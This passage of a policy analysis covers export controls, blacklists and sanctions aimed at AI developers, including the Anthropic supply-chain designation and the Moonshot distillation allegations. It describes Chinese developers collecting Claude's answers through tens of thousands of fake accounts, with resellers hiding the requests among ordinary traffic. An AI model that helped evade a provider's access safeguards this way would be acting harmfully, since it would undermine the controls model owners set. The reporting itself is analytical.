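This defense works well for new sales, where a chip crosses a border. It is weaker when an operator already has the chips and only takes on a new customer. BIS can point out that its regulations treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, but the chip stays in the same rack with the same owner, and the operator will say it is selling a service. The 90-day deadline for existing customers is even more doubtful because, according to WilmerHale, the rule does not identify which prohibition a license would lift. Punishing companies for rentals before November 2026 would be hardest to defend, since they could show a court BIS's own advice.

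The question may take years to reach a court. The 2018 act exempts BIS from the usual rulemaking procedures and most of the usual judicial review, and a foreign data center that wants more Nvidia chips has little reason to sue the agency that licenses them.

BIS would also keep much of its leverage if it lost in court. In the five countries with a diversion risk, a data center without an American parent needs a license for its chips. BIS clearly has the authority to regulate physical goods and their destination, and it could refuse a license to an operator with too many Chinese customers. It could not do this in Japan or most of Europe without adding them to the list of countries where chips need a license. The legal doubt therefore matters most for deals like Tencent's.

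### Bans on services to Russia

The United States and the European Union have avoided this problem with Russia by restricting services directly, so the restrictions apply even if no chip crosses a border.

OFAC's ban of June 2024, which took effect that September, covers only certain cloud services to Russia. For example, an American company may not run a Russian factory's design software on its servers. But the ban does not name plain computing power, so it does not clearly stop the same company from renting AI chips to a Russian developer that is not on a sanctions list. If the chips are in a third country, BIS's November rule now applies to the rental, because Russia is in Country Group D:5.

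The EU's ban of November 2025 comes much closer to a prohibition on renting computing power to AI developers, because it names high-performance computing services. It also covers access to models, so a European provider that no longer rents out chips could still break it by offering a Russian customer a finished model over the internet. Ashurst describes the ban as applying to services for Russia in general, while REVERA stresses the Russian state sector, so a provider with a private Russian customer would need to check the regulation itself.

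These bans and the November rule have nearly opposite gaps. A Malaysian company that rents Nvidia chips to a Russian developer is outside the EU's ban if no European owners or staff are involved, but it falls under the BIS rule once it passes the threshold. A French company that rents out chips made without American technology is outside the BIS rule but has to obey the EU's ban from the first hour, because that ban depends on the type of service rather than the number of chips.

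The United States could use the same method against Chinese developers. OFAC's ban rests on a presidential order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president prohibit many kinds of dealings with foreigners once he has declared an emergency. A similar order against renting computing power to companies from China would bind American providers, including at their data centers in Virginia, without relying on the definition of an export. It would not bind the Malaysian company, so the government would still have to restrict that company's chip supply or threaten it with a secondary sanction. American cloud companies would also lose more revenue than they did under the Russian ban, because most large Western technology companies had already left Russia by 2024 and had little revenue to lose there.

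## Blacklisting named firms, their subsidiaries and their owners

A blacklist covers companies that a government has named, whereas the November 2026 rule covers customers based on where they have their headquarters. A government can therefore use a blacklist to restrict one company without restricting its competitors. But it has to name the right legal entities, and a company can set up a new one faster than officials can list it.

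### How a firm gets on and off the lists

A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides which firms go on the Entity List. Any of these agencies can propose a firm, and the committee normally votes within 30 days. According to BIS's rule on affiliates in the Federal Register (2025), the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the firm has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the one for a criminal conviction, and BIS does not have to hear from the firm before listing it. When BIS listed the AI developer Zhipu and nine related companies in January 2025, the restrictions took effect on the day of publication, with about a month's grace for goods already in transit.

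The grounds for listing are broad enough to cover a main target's indirect suppliers. In March 2025, BIS listed two Suzhou companies for selling products to other Chinese companies that supplied Huawei and other listed firms (Federal Register, 2025).

Removing a firm from the list is harder than adding one, because BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a unanimous committee vote for removal but only a majority vote for addition. If the Defense Department alone wants to keep a firm on the list, the other agencies have to take the matter to a higher committee, and possibly to the president. A listed firm can request removal in writing, which BIS estimates takes 15 hours of work, but it cannot use the ordinary export-control appeals process if the committee refuses. The difficulty of removal weakens listing as a means of coercion, because a developer that changes its conduct still needs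 every agency to agree that it has.

Removal from the list can also depend on diplomacy. The January 2025 notice that added Zhipu removed three Indian nuclear organizations (Federal Register, 2025). BIS justified the removals mostly by citing energy cooperation and the partnership between the United States and India.

OFAC can put a firm on the SDN list only under a legal program, usually a presidential emergency order that describes who may be sanctioned. It then collects evidence that the firm fits the description, which can include classified reports and newspaper articles. Here again, OFAC needs only a reason to believe, not proof. An AI developer in Hangzhou would have to fit an existing order, for example by supplying Russia's military, or the president would have to write a new one. OFAC gives no warning, because a firm that expected a freeze would move its money.

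A firm on the SDN list can petition OFAC for removal by arguing that the evidence was wrong or that circumstances have changed, or by offering to reorganize. The Russian aluminum producer Rusal and its parent En+ got off the list by reorganizing in January 2019, after the sanctioned billionaire Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in En+ from about 70 percent to about 45 percent and gave up control of its board. Deripaska stayed on the list. OFAC has no deadline for answering a petition, and although a firm can sue, American courts rarely overrule the Treasury on national security.

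### Which list stops a cloud contract

The two lists have very different consequences for a cloud provider. The table shows how each affects dealings with a Chinese developer, assuming no license or other sanction applies.

| Dealing | Developer on the Entity List | Developer on the SDN list |
|---|---|---|
| Selling it AI chips | License needed, usually refused | Prohibited for US persons |
| Renting it chips in Virginia | Not prohibited by the listing | Prohibited |
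| A Malaysian company renting it American chips in Malaysia | Depends on the November 2026 rule, not on the listing | Prohibited if US persons take part; otherwise a risk of secondary sanctions |
| Paying to use its model | Generally allowed | Prohibited for US persons |

An Entity List restriction applies when the listed firm is a party to the supply of an item, such as its buyer or end user. BIS's regulations define the end user as the person abroad who receives the item and ultimately uses it. A developer that rents a chip over a network uses it but never receives it. BIS could argue that a data center built for a single listed developer is a disguised sale to that developer, but that argument would be hard to make about a provider with hundreds of customers. The provider would still need a license to send controlled software or technical data to the listed developer as part of the service.

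An SDN listing would therefore stop most American cloud contracts at once, while an Entity listing mainly stops deliveries. The two can also overlap, because BIS requires a license to supply any item it controls to firms that OFAC blocks under certain programs. A foreign company outside OFAC's jurisdiction may still need a BIS license to pass on a chip to one of these firms.

### New companies, old subsidiaries and sold businesses

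Until 2025, BIS restrictions on a listed firm also applied to its branches, but not to "legally distinct" subsidiaries unless BIS listed those too. The listed firm could therefore keep trading through a company it already owned or had just created.

Such a gap can last for years, as it did with Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 but not its subsidiaries, which did much of the group's server business. According to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*, chip companies and their advisers then tried to work out whether they had to stop supplying the subsidiaries. Reuters could not establish whether AMD and Nvidia had continued to supply them. BIS listed six of the subsidiaries in March 2025.

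BIS accused the Inspur units of helping to build supercomputers for the Chinese military, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce limits 19 Chinese, Taiwanese companies from buying U.S. tech*. It also set stricter terms than usual. A notation on the entries extends the license requirement to some foreign-made products that depend on American technology, and BIS reviews applications under a "policy of denial" instead of a presumption of denial. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, predicted that this would reduce the revenue of large American chip companies, which suggests its author thought they had still been selling to Inspur.

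The same notice covered Nettrix, which former executives of the supercomputer maker Sugon set up after BIS listed Sugon in 2019. Nettrix became a major producer of AI servers, with access to the American suppliers that Sugon had lost. Sinocism calls it an "effective cutout" for Sugon, but to suppliers it was a new, unlisted customer. Such a company can trade until someone in government connects it with the old one and persuades the committee to list it, which took about five years in this case.

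In October 2019, BIS blacklisted only the Beijing subsidiary of SenseTime, a Chinese developer of facial recognition and later of language models, over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. When SenseTime sold shares to the public in 2021, it told investors that the restrictions did not cover the group's other companies, which were legally distinct. A supplier could therefore deliver to one of those companies, as long as it had no reason to think that the goods would end up with the Beijing subsidiary.

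When BIS listed Huawei in May 2019, the company's server business depended on Intel processors. In November 2021 Huawei sold the business, now called xFusion, to a buyer backed by the government of Henan province. As an unlisted company with its own owners, xFusion could buy from American suppliers again. If the sale was genuine, the listing deprived Huawei of the business. But China kept the factories, engineers and customers, so the listing did very little to limit China's supply of servers.

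BIS can also list an address where it suspects goods are being diverted, without naming a company there. Every company that uses the address then needs a license to receive controlled goods. This works against shell companies that share an office, but a server maker with its own factory can register somewhere else.

### Ownership of 50 percent

OFAC's 50 percent rule automatically covers any company in which blocked persons hold a combined stake of at least 50 percent, directly or through other companies. BIS copied this approach in its Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50 percent owned by listed parties.

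National Law Review gives the example of two Entity List companies that hold stakes of 30 and 20 percent in a third:

30% + 20% = 50%

The third company falls under the restrictions because its two owners together hold 50 percent, although neither has a majority. If the second owner sells one percentage point, the total drops to 49 percent and the restrictions no longer apply. When the owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply to the company, even if the owner subject to them holds the smaller stake.

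Coverage then passes down the ownership chain. If the third company owns half of a fourth, the fourth is also restricted, although the two listed firms together indirectly own only 25 percent of it (half of 50 percent). A company in which a listed firm owns 49 percent is not automatically covered, even if the listed firm appoints most of its directors.

The rules test ownership because exporters have to apply the test themselves, even though the sanctioning government cares about who can direct a company's chips and engineers. Exporters can look for a percentage in a share register, but control may rest on a family tie or a private agreement that no outsider can see. The law firm Davis Polk says OFAC put clarity and ease of administration ahead of the widest possible reach. Both agencies can also impose strict liability, so an exporter that had to judge control could be penalized for an honest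 mistake, and would probably refuse any Chinese customer with a complicated ownership structure.

Even the ownership test takes work, because the government's screening list, which exporters search for their customers' names, would no longer include every restricted company. An exporter that knows a listed firm has a stake in its customer, but not how large the stake is, would have to find out, get a license or find an exemption before shipping. BIS also treats a large minority stake or a shared board member as a warning sign that calls for more checks. It expected the main part of the rule to bring in only 170 additional license applications a year. That estimate may be realistic, but more than 170 sales could be affected, because an exporter that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

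#### When OFAC looks behind a sale

Owners can get around a 50 percent test by transferring shares to someone they trust. OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) warns that a transfer on paper does not end a blocked person's interest in property. Its examples include an oligarch who put his jet in a trust for his wife and kept flying in it, and a sanctioned company that changed its name and nominal owners but carried on the same business. OFAC looks for sales below market price, transfers to relatives, deals made close to the date of a listing and signs that the old owner is still involved.

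Davis Polk objects that OFAC's new approach blurs the line between ownership and control that companies had relied on. A blocked person's ability to direct a company might now be enough on its own to block the company, which it was not under the older guidance. Davis Polk also points out that many of the warning signs have innocent explanations, and that OFAC does not explain how a company could resolve them.

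The objection is fair, but a strict ownership test would make sanctions very easy to evade. The guidance does not have the force of law, but OFAC has already imposed large penalties in such cases. In June 2025 it fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing an oligarch's investment through his nephew and for failing to comply with a subpoena. The fine was about 65 times what Microsoft paid in 2023. GVA knew whom it was dealing with, and a cloud provider that knowingly served a blocked AI developer could not count on being treated as leniently as Microsoft.

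#### What the Affiliates Rule would have caught

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, 2025, six weeks after it took effect, as part of a trade truce with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until January 10, 2027. OFAC's 50 percent rule still applies.

BIS adopted the rule, which covers companies at least half owned by listed parties, to stop listed firms from trading through new companies. It would have made little difference to the best-known cases. Inspur Group owned only about a third of its main server company, so BIS would still have had to list that company by name unless other listed parties owned enough of the rest. Former Sugon executives started Nettrix, and the rule would have applied only if Sugon or other listed parties owned at least half of it. Huawei no longer owned xFusion.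 BIS had listed SenseTime's Beijing subsidiary, but restrictions pass only from owners to the companies they own, so the subsidiary's parent and sister companies would not have been covered.

The rule is more useful against wholly owned subsidiaries, which are the easiest kind to create. Without it, a listed developer can register a new subsidiary in Singapore, and an exporter that checks only names will find no match on the list. To avoid the rule, the developer has to find outside owners for more than half of the shares and trust them with the company. Doing so costs money and means giving up some control, and the outside owners may want something in return.

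American subsidiaries are exempt from the BIS rule, though not from OFAC's. A listed Chinese developer's subsidiary in Virginia could therefore buy chips without an export license and run them there, as long as the subsidiary did not send controlled technology to its parent and no other restriction applied.

### What happens to listed firms

*Measuring Smartness* (2016), by Daniel Ahn and Rodney Ludema, compared Russian companies that came under American and European sanctions after 2014 with companies that did not, both before and after the sanctions. On average, sanctioned companies lost about a third of their revenue, more than half of their asset value and about a third of their employees relative to unsanctioned companies.

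These losses are very large, but many of the companies faced asset freezes or limits on credit, so the results are a better guide to what an SDN listing might do than to the effects of the Entity List. The comparison could also overstate the damage. If an unsanctioned company takes over a sanctioned competitor's customers, the gap between them grows by more than the competitor lost.

Huawei's record gives some idea of what export restrictions can do to a single firm. Its annual reports show that revenue rose 19 percent in 2019, the year BIS listed it, and about 4 percent in 2020, then fell 29 percent in 2021. By then, BIS had extended the restrictions to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology. Huawei had also sold its Honor phone brand, and that sale accounts for part of the decline. The timing suggests that the listing did most of its damage after BIS closed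 off foreign substitutes. Huawei still spent about 142 billion yuan a year on research in 2020 and 2021. A smaller company without its reserves might not have been able to maintain its research spending.

American suppliers lose business too, as the New York Fed study of export controls found.

### Zhipu after January 2025

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is the most direct test of what a listing does to an AI developer. BIS listed ten companies in the group because, it said, their AI research advanced China's military modernization. Supplying them with any item under BIS's control requires a license, which BIS presumes it will refuse. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the listing would damage business confidence and foreign partnerships. Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would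 not affect it significantly, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*.

Zhipu had reason to say this whether or not it was true, but its later record supports the claim. In July 2025 it released GLM-4.5, an open-weight language model with 355 billion parameters that ranked among the strongest open models of the time. In January 2026 it raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong, and the next month it released a larger model, GLM-5. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was 191 million yuan, more than four times that of the same period in 2024.

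Zhipu could rely on computing power it did not own. According to its share prospectus, it spent roughly 70 percent of its research budget on computing services in both 2024 and the first half of 2025. A ban on delivering chips to Zhipu does not stop a company that is not blacklisted from buying chips and renting them to Zhipu. Zhipu also had money from Chinese investors, including several city governments. Its earlier backers included Alibaba and Tencent (Malay Mail, 2025), and blacklisting Zhipu did not restrict either of them, because restrictions on a company do not extend to its shareholders.

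Chinese chips helped too, though it is hard to tell how much. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's chips. GLM-Image has about 16 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GLM-4.5's total, so its training does not show that Huawei's chips could have replaced Nvidia's for Zhipu's largest models.

The listing may still have had an effect, since nobody knows what Zhipu would have released without it, and other Chinese developers were growing quickly as well. The United States had restricted sales of the best AI chips to all Chinese companies since 2022, so in early 2025 the listing cut Zhipu off only from weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, and other American goods that its competitors could still buy. Zhipu's disadvantage grew in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licenses for H200s case by case. An unlisted competitor may now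 get a license, while Zhipu still faces a presumption of denial. This suggests that a listing hurts a developer more when the general controls on its country are loose.

### A whole firm or one laboratory

Zhipu does little besides AI, so BIS could list it without affecting much other business. But many of the largest developers belong to groups that also run online shops, payment systems or cloud services. Listing the whole group would cut all of these off from American goods and cost American suppliers far more revenue. It would also make banks and foreign partners wary of millions of transactions that have nothing to do with AI.

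BIS sometimes lists part of an organization without listing the whole. In March 2025 it listed a space research center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not the entire academy. It also removed three Indian nuclear organizations from the list but kept the entry for certain facilities, such as reactors outside international inspection. An exporter can now sell to the Bhabha Atomic Research Center without an Entity List license, but still needs a license if it knows or has reason to know that the goods are for nuclear weapons work or similar activities.

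That approach works tolerably well for a reactor, which stays in place and uses specialized equipment, but AI chips are general-purpose. Suppose a group owns 100,000 of them, and its laboratory uses 20,000. If BIS lists only the laboratory, the parent can assign those 20,000 chips to its cloud business and let the laboratory use them over the internal network. The chips stay within the group, and the parent may be able to keep buying more if the general controls allow it. The laboratory could also transfer its researchers and the unfinished model to a sister company.

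Listing only the laboratory can still be worthwhile if the purpose is to condemn a project or give the parent a reason to close it. A parent with a profitable cloud business has much to lose from a wider listing, and it can avoid one by giving up a single laboratory. To limit computing power, however, BIS would at least have to list the group companies that buy and operate the chips. If the group runs its online shops and AI research on the same machines, that would mean listing almost the whole firm.

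## Acting on those who host, resell or use a model

A government can press hosts, resellers and deployers to drop a developer. Even if the developer keeps its chips, it then loses revenue that helps pay for them, users and their data, and some of the reputation that attracts investors and staff.

### How much a developer depends on its customers

The effect of lost revenue depends on how much of the computing bill the customers were paying:

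fall in computing budget = share paid from sales × share of sales lost

If a developer funds 80 percent of its computing from sales and a sanction removes 30 percent of those sales, its computing budget falls by 24 percent. If it funds only 10 percent from sales and the rest from investors, the same sanction reduces the budget by 3 percent.

Zhipu resembled the second developer. According to its share prospectus, it spent about 1.1 billion yuan on computing services in the first half of 2025, nearly six times its revenue. Losing every customer would therefore have removed at most about a sixth of the money it spent on computing.

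But investors pay because they expect sales later. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, was preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong. It first wanted to raise another round from investors, starting in August, that would reportedly value it at around $50 billion, according to Singh's *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs*. A threat of sanctions might be enough to drive investors away, which could hurt a company in that position more than losing customers. Pressure on customers is weakest against a state-funded developer, because a government that wants the model for its army or its prestige may not care about foreign sales.

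Users and their data are harder for a state to replace. Programmers who try a model on real work show the developer where it fails, which helps the developer improve the next model.

Losing users can also free up a developer's chips. The Russian-language outlet The Insider reports in *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* that Moonshot had to stop accepting new customers days after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked computing power. If some customers left, a developer this short of chips could use the freed capacity for training, as long as it could still pay for it.

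### Government bans and app stores

The customers a government can most easily take away from an AI company are its own agencies. In early 2025 Australia, Taiwan and several American states barred the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app from government devices. The bans can't have cost DeepSeek much revenue, since the app was free. The US Defense Department also keeps a list of companies that it links to China's military, and it added Alibaba and Baidu in June 2026. Listed companies face limits on doing business with the department, but private companies may still buy from them.

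App stores reach many more users. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 after the privacy regulator there raised concerns. People who already had the app could keep using it, the website still worked, and downloads resumed in April.

Congress went much further against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A 2024 law set a maximum penalty of $5,000 per American user for app stores and hosts that kept serving the app under its existing ownership, or $850 billion for its roughly 170 million users. Apple and Google removed the app in January 2025. President Trump said almost immediately that he would not enforce the law, but the companies did not restore the app until February, after they had received written assurances from the attorney general.

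A similar law could remove a developer's chatbot from American phones. It would affect business customers less, because they mostly connect their own software to a model through a programming interface (API) or run their own copy of it, and neither requires an app store.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government put pressure on Anthropic, the leading American developer that makes the Claude models, through its customers. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then wrote that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

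In Fiegerman, Metz and Torrence's *Pentagon casts cloud of doubt over Anthropic's AI business prospects*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called this measure a potential "death blow" because it would have separated Anthropic from partners such as Amazon. Amazon also rents computing power to Anthropic, so the measure would have affected Anthropic's access to chips as well as its sales.

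The formal order in March was much narrower. It required the Pentagon to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, but not in the rest of their business. The two are hard to separate when, for example, a contractor's accounting software has Claude built in. Some contractors may therefore drop Anthropic entirely, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

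Anthropic's executives told the courts that the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026 revenue. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* reports from the filings that one financial technology customer had halved a $10 million contract and that more than 100 corporate customers had asked about the consequences of working with Anthropic. Anthropic had reason to stress these losses because it was asking judges to stop the order. Its valuation rose from $380 billion in February to a reported $900 billion or more by September. Investors evidently did not expect the order to do severe damage to the company, though it might have grown faster otherwise.

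The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept "all lawful use" of its models. After the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, Anthropic went to court rather than accept. On August 27 a federal court in California set aside the designation under the first statute, because that statute requires a risk from an "adversary". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements.

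On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without bad intent. The dissenting judge warned that the government could now use the statute against any contractor that enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

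The second designation remains in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of November 20, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would.

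### Laboratories that refuse customers

Developers can also choose to refuse customers. OpenAI blocked API access from China in July 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its own ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned by firms headquartered in places it does not serve, such as China. Under these terms, a Chinese company cannot use Claude through a subsidiary in Singapore.

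These bans deprive Chinese developers of a programming tool and a source of training material. The training material comes from distillation, in which a developer sends another model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but American laboratories object when competitors distill the laboratories' models, which their terms of service forbid.

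In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting Claude's answers through more than 24,000 fake accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges in all and attributed 3.4 million to Moonshot. Anthropic is an interested party too, because it competes with these companies and would benefit from sanctions on them.

The accounts came from resellers that run large networks of them. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid the distillation requests among ordinary traffic. When Anthropic closed accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

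It is hard to tell how much a developer gains this way. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), they came to 6.8 billion tokens. Moonshot trained its 2025 model, Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times as many. But answers from a strong model can be far more useful for training than ordinary text. DeepSeek showed in 2025 that about 800,000 examples were enough to pass on much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models. Distillation therefore probably saves a developer research and some computing power, but the developer still needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers.

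The laboratories' defenses seem to have improved since February. In late November, people familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*). A ban by two laboratories is therefore much less effective once a third has a model good enough to copy. Closer cooperation might help, but Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that laboratories share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows.

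### The Moonshot affair

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat some leading American models on programming tests at a much lower price, though it trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American technology shares fell.

On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the United States could sanction foreign companies that stole from American ones. He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese models. The next day Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot by name.

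Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, using an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. According to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI*, he also said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Bessent then wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for companies engaged in large-scale covert distillation.

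Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's performance came from its own changes to the model's architecture. On July 27 China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and threatened countermeasures, according to The Indian Express. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it.

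#### The evidence for the allegations

Kratsios did not publish the information he referred to, and researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Some experts doubted that Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models had come out so close together (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Anthropic had reported the 3.4 million exchanges in February, months before K3 appeared, so the exchanges may have helped Moonshot but do not show that it copied Fable.

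Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of answers. That suggests Claude's answers were in K3's training data, but Moonshot could have picked up some of them from public websites. The anonymous accounts in November make it more likely that Moonshot distilled American models. The specific claim about Fable has not been publicly proven.

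If Moonshot acquired GB300 servers, as alleged, somebody probably broke export rules, since the United States bars sales of these chips to Chinese companies. The alleged renting of chips in Thailand was not clearly illegal in July, because BIS had not yet issued its remote-access rule. BIS now maintains that a data center already needed a license if a single Chinese company was its main user.

#### What followed

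Four months later, the government had apparently neither sanctioned Moonshot nor put it on the Entity List. One possible reason is a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping planned for September, which Hamit noted in July might be complicated by new tensions. Another is fear of retaliation, since China controls the supply of critical minerals that American industry needs.

The government acted on Moonshot's possible suppliers instead. BIS investigated how Chinese companies obtained restricted chips, issued the remote-access rule and in November blacklisted Megaspeed, a cloud company it suspected of diverting chips to China (Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and it expects longer gaps between its models if it loses all its overseas computing power.

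An Entity listing might have changed less for Moonshot's customers than the threats implied. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* says a listing would effectively end American access to the models without a license. But a listing does not cover purchases from the listed firm, so American businesses could have kept paying for K3, although cautious ones would probably have stopped.

### Two bills on model extraction

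Two bills in Congress would make distillation an explicit ground for sanctions. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) in April 2026. Four senators from both parties introduced a stricter version, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Both would have the government identify the companies responsible within 180 days and publish a list of them. They differ in what happens next:

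| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee decides by majority vote | BIS must add the companies within 210 days of enactment |
| Asset freeze | The president may impose it | The president must impose it |
| Exemption from penalties | The president can decline to act | The president can issue a waiver after certifying to Congress that it is in the national interest |

Just Security argues for giving the president discretion over sanctions, because a president who can withhold a sanction can offer to do so if a company promises to stop. The BLADE Act makes punishment more certain, which should deter companies that doubt the government will act. Its waiver still allows some bargaining, but the president would have to justify each waiver to Congress.

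The BLADE Act covers developers that extract a closed model's abilities without permission to build or improve another model. Officials could infer this purpose from the number and pattern of requests, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches a competitor's new model. For Entity List purposes, the Act would also cover subsidiaries at least 50 percent owned by the offenders.

Under the bill, using a model's answers for training counts as an attack if the terms of service specifically forbid it, and is allowed if the model's owner agrees. An American laboratory could therefore make a foreign competitor liable to sanctions by changing its terms. Anthropic and OpenAI would also be likely sources of evidence, since the bill tells BIS to consult the owners of models that competitors have tried to copy.

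Both bills also target account resellers. The BLADE Act defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as any foreign person who knowingly creates, sells or brokers an account that lets a "person of concern" get around a laboratory's location restrictions. The Act protects people, such as operators of virtual private networks, who only help users in closed countries reach the open internet.

However, the text has a gap. It directs BIS to look for resellers among "persons of concern", who are mainly companies headquartered in or directed from countries such as China and Russia. Foreign companies from elsewhere qualify if they carry out extraction attacks themselves. An independent reseller in Singapore that sells accounts to a Chinese developer but carries out no attacks itself might meet the definition of a reseller and still escape the penalties.

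Neither bill makes hosting or using a distilled model an offense in itself. But a blocking sanction on the developer would affect payments, hosting agreements and licenses, as Just Security points out. It would leave American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models unsure whether they could continue.

### Weights that anyone can copy

Moonshot publishes its weights, the parameters that make up a trained model. Sanctioning Moonshot or its hosts cannot remove copies that others have already downloaded. The weights of its K3 model occupy about 5.6 terabytes and can be copied in little more than an hour over a fast connection. Semafor's technology editor makes this objection, saying that you "can't stop software at the border".

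Running K3 is harder than copying it. It needs about 20 GB300-class chips just to hold its parameters in memory. Compressed to a quarter of the size, it could run on a single server with eight such chips, which is still beyond most individuals and small companies. They depend on hosts, so a ban on hosting would keep many of them from using K3 even though the file is freely available. But large companies could run their own copies, and hosts in other countries would remain available to anyone willing to use them.

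To limit Moonshot's next model, sanctions would have to reduce the company's income. When an American host downloads a published model and charges customers to use it, the developer may earn nothing. Moonshot's license for Kimi K2, for example, let hosts use the model without payment and required only the largest commercial users to display its name. A ban on such hosts would reduce Moonshot's publicity, but the company might gain paying customers outside the United States, because the hosts compete with its own service.

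This also makes the popularity of Chinese models a poor measure of their developers' income. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives customers access to hundreds of models, Chinese models have made up at least 30 percent of weekly enterprise use since February 2026, according to Singh. Some of what customers pay to use them goes to independent hosts. To reduce a developer's income, a government would do better to stop payments for the developer's own service than to pursue everyone who runs a copy of the model.

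#### The exemption for informational materials

American sanctions law may exempt model weights themselves from restrictions. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the basis for most OFAC sanctions, does not let the president restrict, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 to cover any format or medium. Its examples include publications, films, artworks and CD-ROMs.

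In 2020 two federal courts relied partly on the exemption to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, because the ban would have indirectly restricted the videos that people shared on it.

There is a good argument that the same protection covers a published weights file. The file is a finished set of numbers that anyone can download, and OFAC's rules exempt material that is "fully created and in existence" when the transaction takes place. The government could reply that weights are closer to a machine than to a book, since people run them to perform tasks and rarely read them. No court appears to have settled the question.

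Even a broad reading of the exemption would probably not protect Moonshot's paid service. A customer who sends K3 a question pays for an answer that does not exist yet, and OFAC does not exempt made-to-order work or technical support. The government could therefore block payments to Moonshot while still allowing downloads. The BLADE Act's asset freezes would presumably face the same limit, because the bill requires the president to impose them under IEEPA.

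The exemption does not apply to the Entity List, which has a different legal basis, but export controls generally don't cover published software either. Congress could also pass a separate law, as it did with TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law largely because of the data the app collected from its American users. A bank that runs K3 on its own isolated servers sends no data to Moonshot, so the government would need another justification, such as evidence of a hidden backdoor in the model.

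## How targets replace a blocked intermediary

When a government stops one company from supplying an AI developer, the developer looks for another. What it loses depends on how much the remaining providers can spare:

capacity lost = capacity the blocked providers supplied − spare capacity of providers still willing to serve

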